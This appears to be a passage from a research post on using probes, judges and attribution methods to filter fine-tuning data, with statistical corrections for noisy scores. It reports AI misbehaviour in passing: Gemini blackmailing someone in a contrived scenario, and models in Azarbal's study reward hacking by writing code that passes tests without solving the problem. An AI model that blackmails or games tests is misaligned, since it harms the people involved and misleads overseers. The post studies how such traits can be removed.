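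Deletion is the best choice when the probe may have wrongly flagged many examples that are unrelated to the behaviour, and the dataset has plenty of similar ones. Swapping the preference labels requires a high-precision probe and a rejected response worth learning from. If both responses in a pair are harmful, swapping only teaches the model to prefer the other harmful one. Rewriting makes sense when the probe identifies the right topic but doesn't distinguish examples that encourage the behaviour from those that discourage it. Developers then have to write a new response to suit each prompt, because a stock refusal is wrong for every harmless request the probe flags.

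## When filtering fails, is the probe to blame?

Suppose developers remove the documents a probe flags and retrain the model, but the behaviour they wanted to remove stays the same. The probe may have mismeasured the concept, so the removed documents contained little of it. The documents may have contained the concept but had little effect on the behaviour, which is an attribution error. Or the behaviour may not depend on any small set of documents, so no filter could have removed it. A more accurate probe helps only in the first case.

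A simple calculation shows how filtering can seem to fail even with a perfect probe. Suppose the training documents supply a total push S towards a behaviour, and the trained model shows the behaviour at a rate of S/(S + 1). With S = 50, the rate is 98%. If filtering with a perfect probe removes 90% of the push, S falls to 5, but the rate only falls to 83%. With S = 1, the same removal cuts the rate from 50% to 9%.

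### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

The risky-finance test was a trial run for a larger experiment, in which Rosser and Lee tried to remove ordinary habits from a version of OLMo 3 7B. They started from the model after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They then trained it to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). To save compute, they used about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of Ai2's data, and trained only a small set of added weights.

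They chose seven behaviours that differed before and after fine-tuning: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with a linear probe, a language model judge, activation shifts and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number of documents at random.

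Only refusal responded clearly to filtering, and the probe and the judge worked best for it. For the other six behaviours, the methods generally did no better than random removal. Validating feelings is the most puzzling case. Only about 50 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 (1.2%) contain the word "feeling". A filter that removes 2,500 documents could remove all of these, but the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

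Mismeasurement alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because four quite different methods failed, and the same methods had found most of the bad documents in the risky-finance test. It could still be the cause, though. For example, the judge was prompted to ignore each document's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference and hedging, which may be a poor way to find documents that validate feelings.

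The experiment could also have missed moderate effects. Rosser and Lee tested each behaviour with 100 questions. If answers are scored yes or no and about half show the behaviour, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A filter that beat random removal by 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Filtering with the probe for ethical frameworks seemed to work, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour, apparently because the training run had failed to produce a proper assistant. Measuring behaviours that a filter isn't supposed to change can expose such misleading successes.

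### Behaviours that were already there

Rosser and Lee propose two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread over all the data, or the model may already have learned them in mid-training as part of an assistant's character, which almost any fine-tuning then brings out.

They next fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Both versions still showed the liberal lean and the both-sides habit. They used bold type and validated feelings less prominently, and their refusals did not increase. When the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal was added back, the coding-only model began to refuse.

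Other tests support the idea that most of the behaviours came from mid-training. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," made most of its behaviours, though not refusal, more like the fine-tuned model's. Rosser and Lee also cut off responses from Ai2's finished model just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. Most of the behaviours appeared in both continuations, but validating feelings and refusing seemed to require fine-tuning.

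Validating feelings therefore doesn't fit this pattern well, since fine-tuning seems to have taught the habit but filtering didn't remove it. When Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment from a model without mid-training, filtering 10% of the data reduced the habit somewhat. However, models that scored lower on a behaviour often also scored lower on acting as an assistant at all. This problem affects the main experiment too, because the fine-tuned model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's finished model.

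### Bold type, a nearly error-free label

Bold type can be found without a probe. In the training data, a pair of asterisks marks each end of a bold passage, so a text search finds it almost without error. Rosser and Lee stripped these marks from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of its answers containing bold type did not fall. Stripping the marks should be at least as effective as deleting the responses that contain them, because the model still trains on the same responses in plain type. If the result is right, filtering with even a perfect probe for bold type would not have done better.

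A reader who used Claude to attempt a quick replication found instead that removing the bold from the right data did help. According to this reader, the original test had removed bold only from the coding data, although Rosser and Lee describe stripping every mark. The reader also found bold type in 69% of the answers before fine-tuning, compared with the original 29%, possibly because the questions were different. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle mistakes.

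The disagreement matters because the bold test is the strongest evidence that the probe wasn't at fault. If bold type was stripped only from the coding data, the model could have learned the habit from the remaining documents, and the test would be weak evidence about the effect of a complete filter. The measure was also coarse, since it counted an answer with one bold word the same as an answer with twenty. Filtering can sometimes reduce formatting, as Bhalla and colleagues found when they filtered tokens in preference training.

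### When the attribution method is at fault

Finding out when attribution methods fail requires knowing which documents taught a model something. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value. The model could learn a function's value only from the documents about that function. The researchers then varied how many documents taught each fact and checked whether attribution methods ranked those documents highest.

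TRAK's recall fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that had the same format as the test question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. Simple word matching did well throughout because the relevant documents contained the function's name. The gradient methods therefore missed evidence that was in the text.

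Part of the problem is the loss function. The usual loss for a token to which the model gives probability p is −log p. If one uses the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], instead, the two gradients are related by

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)]

When the model has learned a fact well, the probability p that it assigns to the token stating the fact is close to 1. At p = 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient, so that token contributes little. Averaging over all tokens reduces its contribution further, much as averaging activations makes a short harmful passage harder for a probe to detect.

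Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on a method that compares gradients without curvature, using 50 documents per fact and the distracting documents. Recall was 1% with neither remedy, 35% with log-odds alone, 30% when only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens were kept, and 100% with both.

A failed gradient-based filter may therefore be weak evidence about whether the behaviour can be removed. Repetition makes the failure harder to diagnose because, when many documents teach the same thing, attribution methods find fewer of them and the model can also relearn the behaviour from those that remain.

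### Dropping and swapping in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports similar failures in Gemini and describes a different way to investigate them. Supervised fine-tuning is a natural place to look for the causes of Gemini's behaviour, because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that models given only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished versions on a range of safety tests.

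The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: not believing that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing negative emotions when repeatedly told it is wrong. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, varying only which model had written the responses. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but largely disappeared with OLMo's original responses or with responses from the open models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

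They then changed only a small part of the data. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest produced date confusion, while the reverse removed it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the others, the date confusion hardly changed. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

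This makes sense if the trait depends on the proportion of the relevant evidence that favours it, rather than on the total. Suppose, using weights invented for illustration, that each of the 734 date prompts counts as one unit of evidence about how to treat dates, and each of the other 9,266 counts as a twentieth of a unit, or 463 units in all. All the evidence favours confusion when every response is Gemini's, and all the remaining evidence still favours it when the date prompts are dropped. When the date prompts are kept but their responses are swapped, only 463 of the 1,197 units favour confusion, or 39%.

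A perfect detector of date-related responses would have selected roughly these 734 prompts, and developers who deleted them would have concluded that the detector had failed. Google DeepMind makes a related point about attribution methods that predict the effect of removing a little data. These methods suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not behaviours that any sufficiently large part of the data can produce.

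The post lists seven hypotheses about why filters fail, and its experiments weaken several of them:

| Hypothesis | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| Responses carry hidden signals between models that began with the same initial weights (subliminal learning) | Unlikely, since the two Gemini models began with different ones |
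| Fine-tuning makes the model adopt a Gemini character it learned in pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, since the three traits responded differently |
| The remaining responses imply a character that would have the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| The training prompts don't settle how to behave in the test | Possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whatever the responses | Possible for negative emotion, but not the main cause of the other two traits |
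| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Contradicted for date confusion and blackmail |

The probe is clearly at fault only under the first hypothesis. If the trait persists because of mild examples that the filter missed, a more sensitive probe with a lower threshold might find them. But if the remaining responses all imply the same character, there may be nothing in any single document for the probe to find.

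The mild support comes from mixing the two sets of responses at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's responses, so it seems to accumulate from many examples. The source of blackmail was harder to identify. Its rate changed with almost every subset the researchers tried, and it rose when they used Gemini's responses for just 89 safety prompts that one of the models had refused, so role-play is probably not the only source. The results are preliminary, and the researchers chose most of the subsets by guesswork.

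### Why test models can flatter a probe

Researchers usually validate their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn that training on a narrow dataset can make a concept unnaturally prominent. They describe models with implanted false facts that were too easy to audit because their activations reflected those facts before anyone asked about them.

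Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the effect in 33 such models. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activation over the first few tokens. A language model given an interpretation of these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without that interpretation, it identified the subject for 39%, even with ten times as many test questions. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

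The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Since every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by always representing that theme. In two of three models, cancelling the difference made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of the two, the average grade never rose above "identified the general subject".

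Diluting the training data doesn't reliably fix this, however. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirk using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

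More realistic training made a clearer difference. When Szablewski and colleagues built the quirk into the original preference data instead of adding it afterwards, the oracles usually did worse. The oracles found the quirk 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 also consists largely of other models' answers, so ordinary training may resemble the harder case.

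Neither study used probes to filter documents, so their results bear on filtering only indirectly. A prominent theme should make a direction easier to fit, especially for methods that use the shift in activations during fine-tuning. But planted datasets have a bigger advantage. In the risky-finance test, the planted documents caused all the misalignment, so a filter that found them was bound to work. Filtering isn't guaranteed to work on ordinary behaviours, although it sometimes does, as Goodfire showed with OLMo 2.

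### Tests that separate the explanations

The most direct way to test whether the probe is to blame is to filter with true labels instead, or with a text search where one is accurate enough. If that works where the probe failed, the probe is at fault. If it also fails, a better probe for the same concept won't help, but a probe for a different concept might.

Azarbal describes such a case in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. A model generated solutions under a prompt that encouraged reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. Azarbal kept only honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o hacked more often than before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high hacking rates to begin with, hacked less.

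The labels were correct about the final answers, but the reasoning in half of the 146 examples mentioned test cases, and in 32% it included a stated intention to pass them. The models may have learned to think about the tests. If so, a rough probe for that kind of reasoning could filter the data better than a perfect label for hacking. Training on the answers alone would be a good check.

**Random removal.** Retraining after removing the same amount of data at random also controls for the length of training. *LoRIF* (2026) points out that deleting data reduces the number of training steps if the model still makes the same number of passes through the data. In the OLMo 3 experiment, Rosser and Lee removed more and more documents to reduce the both-sides habit. The habit declined equally whether the judge picked the documents or they were picked at random, so without this control the judge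 would have seemed to work.

A second control tests the attribution separately from the label. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, compares removing the highest-ranked examples of one kind with removing random examples of the same kind. If both removals change the behaviour equally, that kind of data affects the behaviour, but the ranking adds no useful information beyond the label.

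**Adding flagged data back** tests whether the flagged documents can produce the behaviour, even if other documents can too. It requires a model that lacks the behaviour, such as the coding-only model that didn't refuse. Random documents are again the right control, because a quarter of the OLMo 3 data is over 6,000 documents, and a random selection of that size would also contain some refusals.

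If replacing the responses to flagged prompts removes a behaviour that deleting the flagged examples does not, the probe has found the right prompts. As a control, developers should also replace the responses to an equal number of random prompts, since any large change to the data may affect the behaviour.

| Result | What it implies about the probe |
|---|---|
| True labels work, but the probe's flags don't | It misses documents that matter, or its cut-off is wrong |
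| True labels fail too | More accuracy on this concept won't help |
| Random removal works as well as the probe | Its ranking adds nothing for deletion, for any of the three reasons |
| Adding flagged documents produces the behaviour, but random ones don't | It finds relevant documents, even if deleting them fails |
| Swapping works, but dropping doesn't | It finds the right prompts, and deletion is the wrong intervention |
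| Neither swapping nor dropping works | It may have found the wrong prompts, or the behaviour may have other sources |

Retraining was the largest cost in the OLMo 3 experiment, so the order of the tests matters. Filtering with true labels is a good first test, because if it fails, improving the probe for that concept is pointless. For the habit of validating feelings, developers could delete all 300 documents that contain the word "feeling" and retrain a few times with different seeds. If the habit persisted, they could stop looking for a better probe for those documents and try rewriting the responses instead.

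## Can a second measurement correct the first?

A second score is often easier to get than checked labels. Developers can fit another probe, read another layer, or ask a language model to grade the same documents. If the errors in the two scores are independent, researchers can use the agreement between the scores to estimate how noisy they are and correct for attenuation without any true labels. But two scores for the same text usually share some errors, and these calculations can't distinguish a shared error from the concept.

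### Reliability from two scores

Suppose each document has two scores, W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂, where X is the true amount of the concept. The noise terms U₁ and U₂ are independent of X and of each other. The only thing the scores have in common is then X, so across many documents

cov(W₁, W₂) = var(X)

If both scores are equally noisy, dividing by the variance of either one gives their correlation:

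corr(W₁, W₂) = var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = λ

If the scores from the two measurements each have a true variance of 0.6 and a noise variance of 0.4, their correlation is 0.6, which is also the reliability of each.

If one score is noisier than the other, the correlation is √(λ₁λ₂) instead. A probe with a reliability of 0.6 and a judge with a reliability of 0.9 have a correlation of 0.73, which is too high as an estimate of the probe's reliability and too low for the judge's. A third score with independent errors lets us estimate each reliability separately. For example, λ₁ = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between Wᵢ and Wⱼ.

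In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman used reliabilities to correct correlations for noise:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(λ_W λ_Y)

Suppose a probe's scores correlate at 0.35 with the measured change in a model's behaviour. If the scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the behaviour measurements have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.35/√(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.51. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives this formula from two measurements of each variable, assuming that the errors are unrelated to one another and to the true values.

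The formula can fail badly when the reliabilities are poorly estimated. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) applied it to two scores that researchers use to decide which training images to discard. One score measures the size of a network's prediction error early in training, and the other measures how much the predicted probability of the correct answer fluctuates. Both change with the random seed. Within each of 100 image classes, Li and Ni averaged the scores over two seeds and corrected the correlation between them. In 70 classes the result was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by such small numbers gives enormous results.

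Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence ranges. In simulations with 500 examples, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 examples and a reliability of 0.2, the rule made no correction 87% of the time and did about as well as never correcting.

They also found that when both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28, which simulations suggest would raise the estimate by about 0.15. They therefore took the two scores from different runs and estimated the reliabilities from two further runs. On all 50,000 images, the correction raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. The true value is unknown, so this result doesn't show how accurate the correction is.

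### One score as an instrument for the other

Researchers who want the size of an effect, rather than a correlation, can use one score as an instrument for the other. The instrumental-variable estimate of β, the effect of one more unit of the concept on behaviour Y, is

cov(Y, W₂) / cov(W₁, W₂)

The noise drops out because no score is multiplied by itself. U₂ is unrelated to Y, so the numerator is β·var(X). U₁ and U₂ are unrelated to each other, so the denominator is var(X) and the ratio is β. The plain slope instead divides by var(W₁), which is the covariance of W₁ with itself and so includes all of its noise.

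Suppose β is 0.5, the true variance is 0.6 and the noise variance is 0.4. The covariance between behaviour and either score is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If half the noise variance, 0.2, comes from an error that both scores share, the covariance between the scores is 0.8 instead of 0.6.

| | Correlation between scores | Plain slope | Instrumental-variable slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.6 | 0.3/1.0 = 0.30 (60% of the effect) | 0.3/0.6 = 0.50 (100%) |
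| Half the noise shared | 0.8 | 0.3/1.0 = 0.30 (60%) | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 (75%) |

Sharing errors makes the probes agree more closely, so they look more reliable just when the correction is getting worse.

The method assumes that W₂ is related to the true concept, that the error in W₂ is unrelated to the error in W₁, and that W₂ is unrelated to anything else that changes the behaviour. If the first assumption fails, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is unstable. If two flattery probes both give high scores to essays that criticise flattery, and those essays make the model less flattering, the last two assumptions both fail. The estimate can then have the wrong sign, as it can with one probe.

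W₂ can use a different scale from W₁. If a judge's grade rises by b points for each unit of the concept, b cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. But W₁ needs a meaningful scale, since the estimate is the effect of one unit of W₁.

Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. If the correlation between the scores is 0.6, the standard error is about 1.7 times (1/0.6) that of the plain slope. The estimate grows by the same factor, so the correction changes the estimated size of an effect but doesn't strengthen the evidence that the effect exists.

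### Averaging several probes

A simpler use of extra scores is to average them. If K equally noisy scores have independent errors, averaging divides the noise variance by K, and the reliability becomes

Kλ / (1 + (K − 1)λ)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.8/2.2, or 0.82, for the average of three probes that each have a reliability of 0.6 and independent errors. If the probes share half of their noise variance, averaging reduces only the other half. The reliability of the three-probe average is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2/3), or 0.69, and adding more probes cannot raise it above 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

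Whether a second probe can correct the first therefore depends on which sources of error differ between them. For example, *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used ensembles of ten probes, each fitted to a random resample of the same examples at the same layer. Resampling makes the ensemble depend less on any one example, but it doesn't remove the misleading correlations in the set.

Averaging can be almost useless if it covers the wrong source of error, as Noël (2026) shows in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël measured how reliably four models could be ranked by their awareness of being tested, using the accuracy of difference-of-means probes for that awareness. Six prompts that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use were combined into 36 pairs, and each pair was used with the same tasks. With one pair of prompts and one set of tasks, the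 reliability was 0.018. Using a fitted statistical model, Noël estimated that averaging over unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while averaging over unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. These figures are for ranking models rather than documents, and they rest on only four models.

### Which pairs have independent errors?

A training audit could use several kinds of second score. The table lists what each pair is likely to share.

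| Pair | Errors that differ | Errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Probes fitted on disjoint examples | Chance differences between the samples | Prompt wording, misleading correlations, choice of layer |
| Probes on two layers | How each layer represents the text | Everything wrong with the examples, and whatever one layer passes to the next |
| Matched dictionary features from two seeds | Effects of the random start | Training data, gaps caused by absorption |
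| Probe and language-model judge | Many errors in reading activations or following instructions | The definition of the concept, and the judge's habits if it also wrote the probe's examples |
| Probe and human reader | Most errors specific to language models | The definition of the concept, ambiguous texts |

**Disjoint examples.** In Noël's experiment, directions built from the same pair of prompts on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different prompt pairs averaged only 0.375, an angle of 68 degrees. A developer who split the tasks in half would conclude that the probe had almost no error, even though different wording in the prompts would have produced a very different direction. The cosine similarity of two directions doesn't directly give the correlation between the scores they assign to documents, but nearly identical directions are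 bound to produce scores that agree.

The result depends on the examples. In another researcher's dataset, where the wording varied between examples, the two halves had a similarity of 0.931. Noël also found that simple word counts could separate the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993, so even probes built from many different prompts may all tend to respond to format. Developers need different prompts, written by different people or models, to detect more of the errors that splitting the examples misses.

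Even the errors from sampling are independent only on average. Once two probes are fitted, the errors in their directions are fixed and may happen to overlap. If the documents vary equally along D directions, and the fitting errors have no preferred direction, the correlation between the two scores' errors is typically around 1/√D, or 0.1 with 100 directions. In the example above, an error correlation of 0.1 would reduce the instrumental-variable slope to 94% of the true effect. Scoring more documents doesn't reduce this error, but averaging the estimates from several pairs of probes does.

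Agreement between probes on two different layers is weak evidence that either probe is right. Much of what a later layer contains comes directly from earlier ones, so if an early layer represents formal text and flattery in similar ways, later layers may too. The two probes are also usually trained on the same examples, so they learn the same misleading correlations.

Often there is no second measurement to compare, because many features have no counterpart in a run with a different seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features in a 512-feature dictionary had a match in a second run, but only 54.5% did in a 32,768-feature dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run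 predicted feature stability with an AUC of 0.869, so developers can partly predict which features are unstable without training more dictionaries.

When a match does exist, it may be too similar to the original feature to be a useful check. Researchers choose the match because its direction is close to the original's, and this favours features with the same errors. If both flattery features miss compliments on users' poems, both will give those documents low scores, and comparing the scores won't reveal the error.

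Kramár and colleagues found some evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes. When the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. This wouldn't happen if the two always failed on the same cases. The advantage shrinks if the language model judge uses the same rubric as the model that wrote the probe's training examples, because a fault in the rubric would then affect both scores. A design like Rosser and Lee's could have this problem.

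Two language models make a worse pair of measurements because they tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from events that surprised everyone, so it may not carry over to judging documents. If errors in judging documents were also correlated at 0.77, the instrumental-variable slope in the example would recover 66% of the effect, only slightly more than the plain slope's 60%.

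*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) scored occupations with two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, and used each model's scores as an instrument for the other's in a wage regression. The two sets of scores were very strongly related, and the study took this as direct evidence that their errors were classical noise. But a strong relationship only shows that the scores have something in common, which could be mistakes shared by two models from the same company.

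Human labels are probably the best check on a probe, because they don't depend on a model's activations or training. The labels can contain mistakes, as long as they differ from the probe's. Seeing the probe's score first could lead a reader to repeat its errors, so readers should label each document before seeing the score. Paying people to read thousands of documents is expensive, so a judge from another model family, with its own instructions, is more practical for large audits.

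Developers with three scores can partly check these judgments. Suppose a probe's estimated effect is 0.375 with another probe as the instrument and 0.5 with a judge as the instrument. If sampling error doesn't explain the difference, at least one of the instruments is invalid. If the two estimates agree, both instruments could still share the same error with the probe.

### Three recent methods

Nobody seems to have used Spearman's correction or instrumental variables in a published audit where a probe selected the training data to remove. The study of image scores by Li and Ni comes closest, but it didn't use a probe or test removals. Most recent work comes from political science, where researchers use language models and other classifiers to measure things like the tone of a speech.

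**Using the score of a similar document.** Canen and Enamorado randomly split a collection of documents into two halves. For each document in one half, they find the most similar document in the other and use its score as the instrument. The two documents should contain about the same amount of the concept, and if the scoring errors are independent across documents, they cancel.

They tested this on simulated documents with a true slope of −2. With 20,000 documents and a medium amount of independent noise, the typical error was 0.68 for the plain slope and 0.17 for their method. They then added the noise to the weights of the scoring formula instead, which made the errors in the documents' scores correlated. The typical error was 1.01 for the plain slope and 0.92 for their method.

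A probe with a wrong direction is much like the simulation with wrong weights. Similar documents have similar activations, so the probe makes similar errors on them, and using a neighbour's score corrects almost none of the error. The method suits a judge whose grades vary randomly from one reading to the next. To correct a probe, developers would need a second direction with different errors, which they could apply to the same document instead of a neighbour.

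Noise multiplies the plain regression slope by λ, or by √λ if researchers standardise the scores. Jerzak and Jessee showed that with standardised scores, the usual instrumental-variable estimate over-corrects, giving 1/√λ times the true effect. If λ = 0.6 and the true effect is 0.5, the plain slope is 0.39 and the instrumental-variable estimate is 0.65.

To correct this, they estimate λ from the correlation between the two scores, then multiply the instrumental-variable slope by √λ. Here 0.65 × √0.6 gives 0.5. Dividing the plain slope by √0.6 gives the same answer. To get two scores, they divide the questions that measure a trait into two sets, repeat this with different divisions and take the median result. The correction assumes that the errors in the two sets are independent and equally large. Averaging the results from both sets makes it less sensitive to unequal errors.

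One application used a survey of 3,059 Americans to estimate how strongly political knowledge, measured by four factual questions, predicts seeing voting as a duty. The plain slope was 0.419, the uncorrected instrumental-variable slope was 1.143, and the corrected slope was 0.620. A statistical model that estimated everything jointly gave 0.668. In simulations based on a larger survey, the corrected estimates had little bias, but their confidence intervals were too narrow when there were few questions.

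For a concept probe, separate sets of training prompts would take the place of separate questions. Noël's results suggest that the sets should differ in wording. Probes trained on two halves of the same set could have a correlation close to 1, and the formula would then barely change the estimate, leaving it wrong.

The usual instrumental-variable estimate also fails for yes-or-no flags, because a flag's error depends on whether the document contains the concept. Suppose two probes each flag 90% of the documents with the concept and 5% of the rest, and make their mistakes independently. Each flag is then 85 percentage points more likely on a document with the concept. The estimate is cov(Y, W₂) / cov(W₁, W₂), where Y is the outcome and W₁ and W₂ are the two flags. The factor of 0.85 appears once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so the estimate is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times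 the true effect. A true effect of 0.5 is estimated as 0.59, which is much closer than the 0.13 that the plain slope gives when 2% of documents contain the concept.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) solves this with at least three labels per document. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns: how common the concept is, and the recall and false positive rate of each label. If the labels' errors are independent and the labels are better than chance, researchers can solve for all seven.

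They can then replace each flag W, which is 1 or 0, with

(W − f) / (r − f)

where r is its recall and f its false positive rate. For the probe above, a flagged document gets 1.12 and an unflagged one gets −0.06. These numbers average exactly 1 over documents with the concept and 0 over the others, so they can stand in for the true labels when researchers estimate an average. The full method combines the adjusted labels so that small mistakes in the estimated rates largely cancel. It also lets the rates vary with features of the text, such as its length, so labels may share errors that those features explain.

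In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, Egami and Shin estimated how much more often Facebook advertisements promoted a candidate than television ones did. Using a majority vote among the three best labels biased the estimate by 0.186 on a true coefficient of 1.314, and only 1.8% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Their method had a bias of 0.002, and 94.8% of its intervals did. The simulation was the most favourable case because its labels were designed to make independent mistakes.

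The new method did less well on real data. Three language models labelled whether each of 1,412 online complaints in China accused officials of wrongdoing. Expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.039, while using one model's labels at a time gave coefficients from −1.869 to −0.388. The new method gave −0.844, and across repeated samples 86% of its intervals contained the expert value. Two of the three models were versions of GPT-4, which may have caused some shared errors.

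Egami and Shin advise grouping labels that are likely to share mistakes and assuming independence only between groups. In a training audit, several probes of the same model could form one group, a judge from another company a second, and human readers a third. With four or more labels, researchers can also test whether the labels fit the assumption of independence, although passing the test doesn't prove the assumption is true.

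### Which document should go?

All these corrections estimate an average effect. They can help a developer decide whether a concept is harmful enough to filter, but they don't improve any document's score. If the corrected effect is 0.5 instead of 0.3, every document's predicted effect grows by the same factor, and the ranking stays the same. An average also can't show which of two equally flattering documents does more harm.

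The second score can still improve the selection if developers combine it with the original. Suppose document A scores 3.0 on the original probe and 1.0 on the second, while document B scores 2.2 on both. Developers using only the original probe would remove A before B. If both probes have a reliability of 0.6 and independent errors, the average score has a reliability of 0.75. The best estimates of the true amounts are then 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.5 for A and 0.75 × 2.2 = 1.65 for B, so developers should remove B first.

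When probes produce flags, developers can require two probes to agree before treating a document as harmful. Suppose the second probe is as accurate as the one in the running example and makes independent mistakes. Both probes then flag 1,620 of the 2,000 harmful documents and only 245 harmless ones. Precision rises from 27% to 87%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%.

If half of the harmless documents that each probe flags are also flagged by the other, the two agree on 2,450 harmless documents instead of 245, and precision is only 40%. The total number of joint flags rises from 1,865 to 4,070. A developer who sees only the flags can't tell whether the larger number means that the probes share errors or that the collection contains more harmful documents.

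## What can a small hand-checked sample correct?

Developers can estimate how often the probe is wrong by reading a random sample of documents and establishing their true labels. They can then use that error rate to estimate how common the concept is and how strongly it affects the model. Statisticians call the checked documents a validation sample. A few hundred are often enough to remove most of the bias, but for a rare concept the corrected estimate can be too imprecise to use.

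### How common is the concept?

In the running example, the probe flags 6.7% of the documents. These are the harmful documents it catches plus the harmless ones it wrongly flags, so if π is the true share of harmful documents, 0.067 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

where specificity is the share of harmless documents that the probe leaves unflagged. Here the result is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 2%, which is the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests.

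The answer is exact only if the error rates are. Suppose developers estimate them from 300 random documents. About 294 will be harmless, and the probe will wrongly flag about 15 of those. If chance makes it 10, the corrected share is 3.8%. If chance makes it 20, the corrected share falls just below zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

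[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

where p is the flagged share among n documents, s is the specificity, r is the recall, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful documents checked. In the example, the 95% margin is ±2.9 percentage points around an estimate of 2%. Nearly all of it comes from the middle term, so scoring more documents with the probe doesn't help. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 2,500 checked harmless documents.

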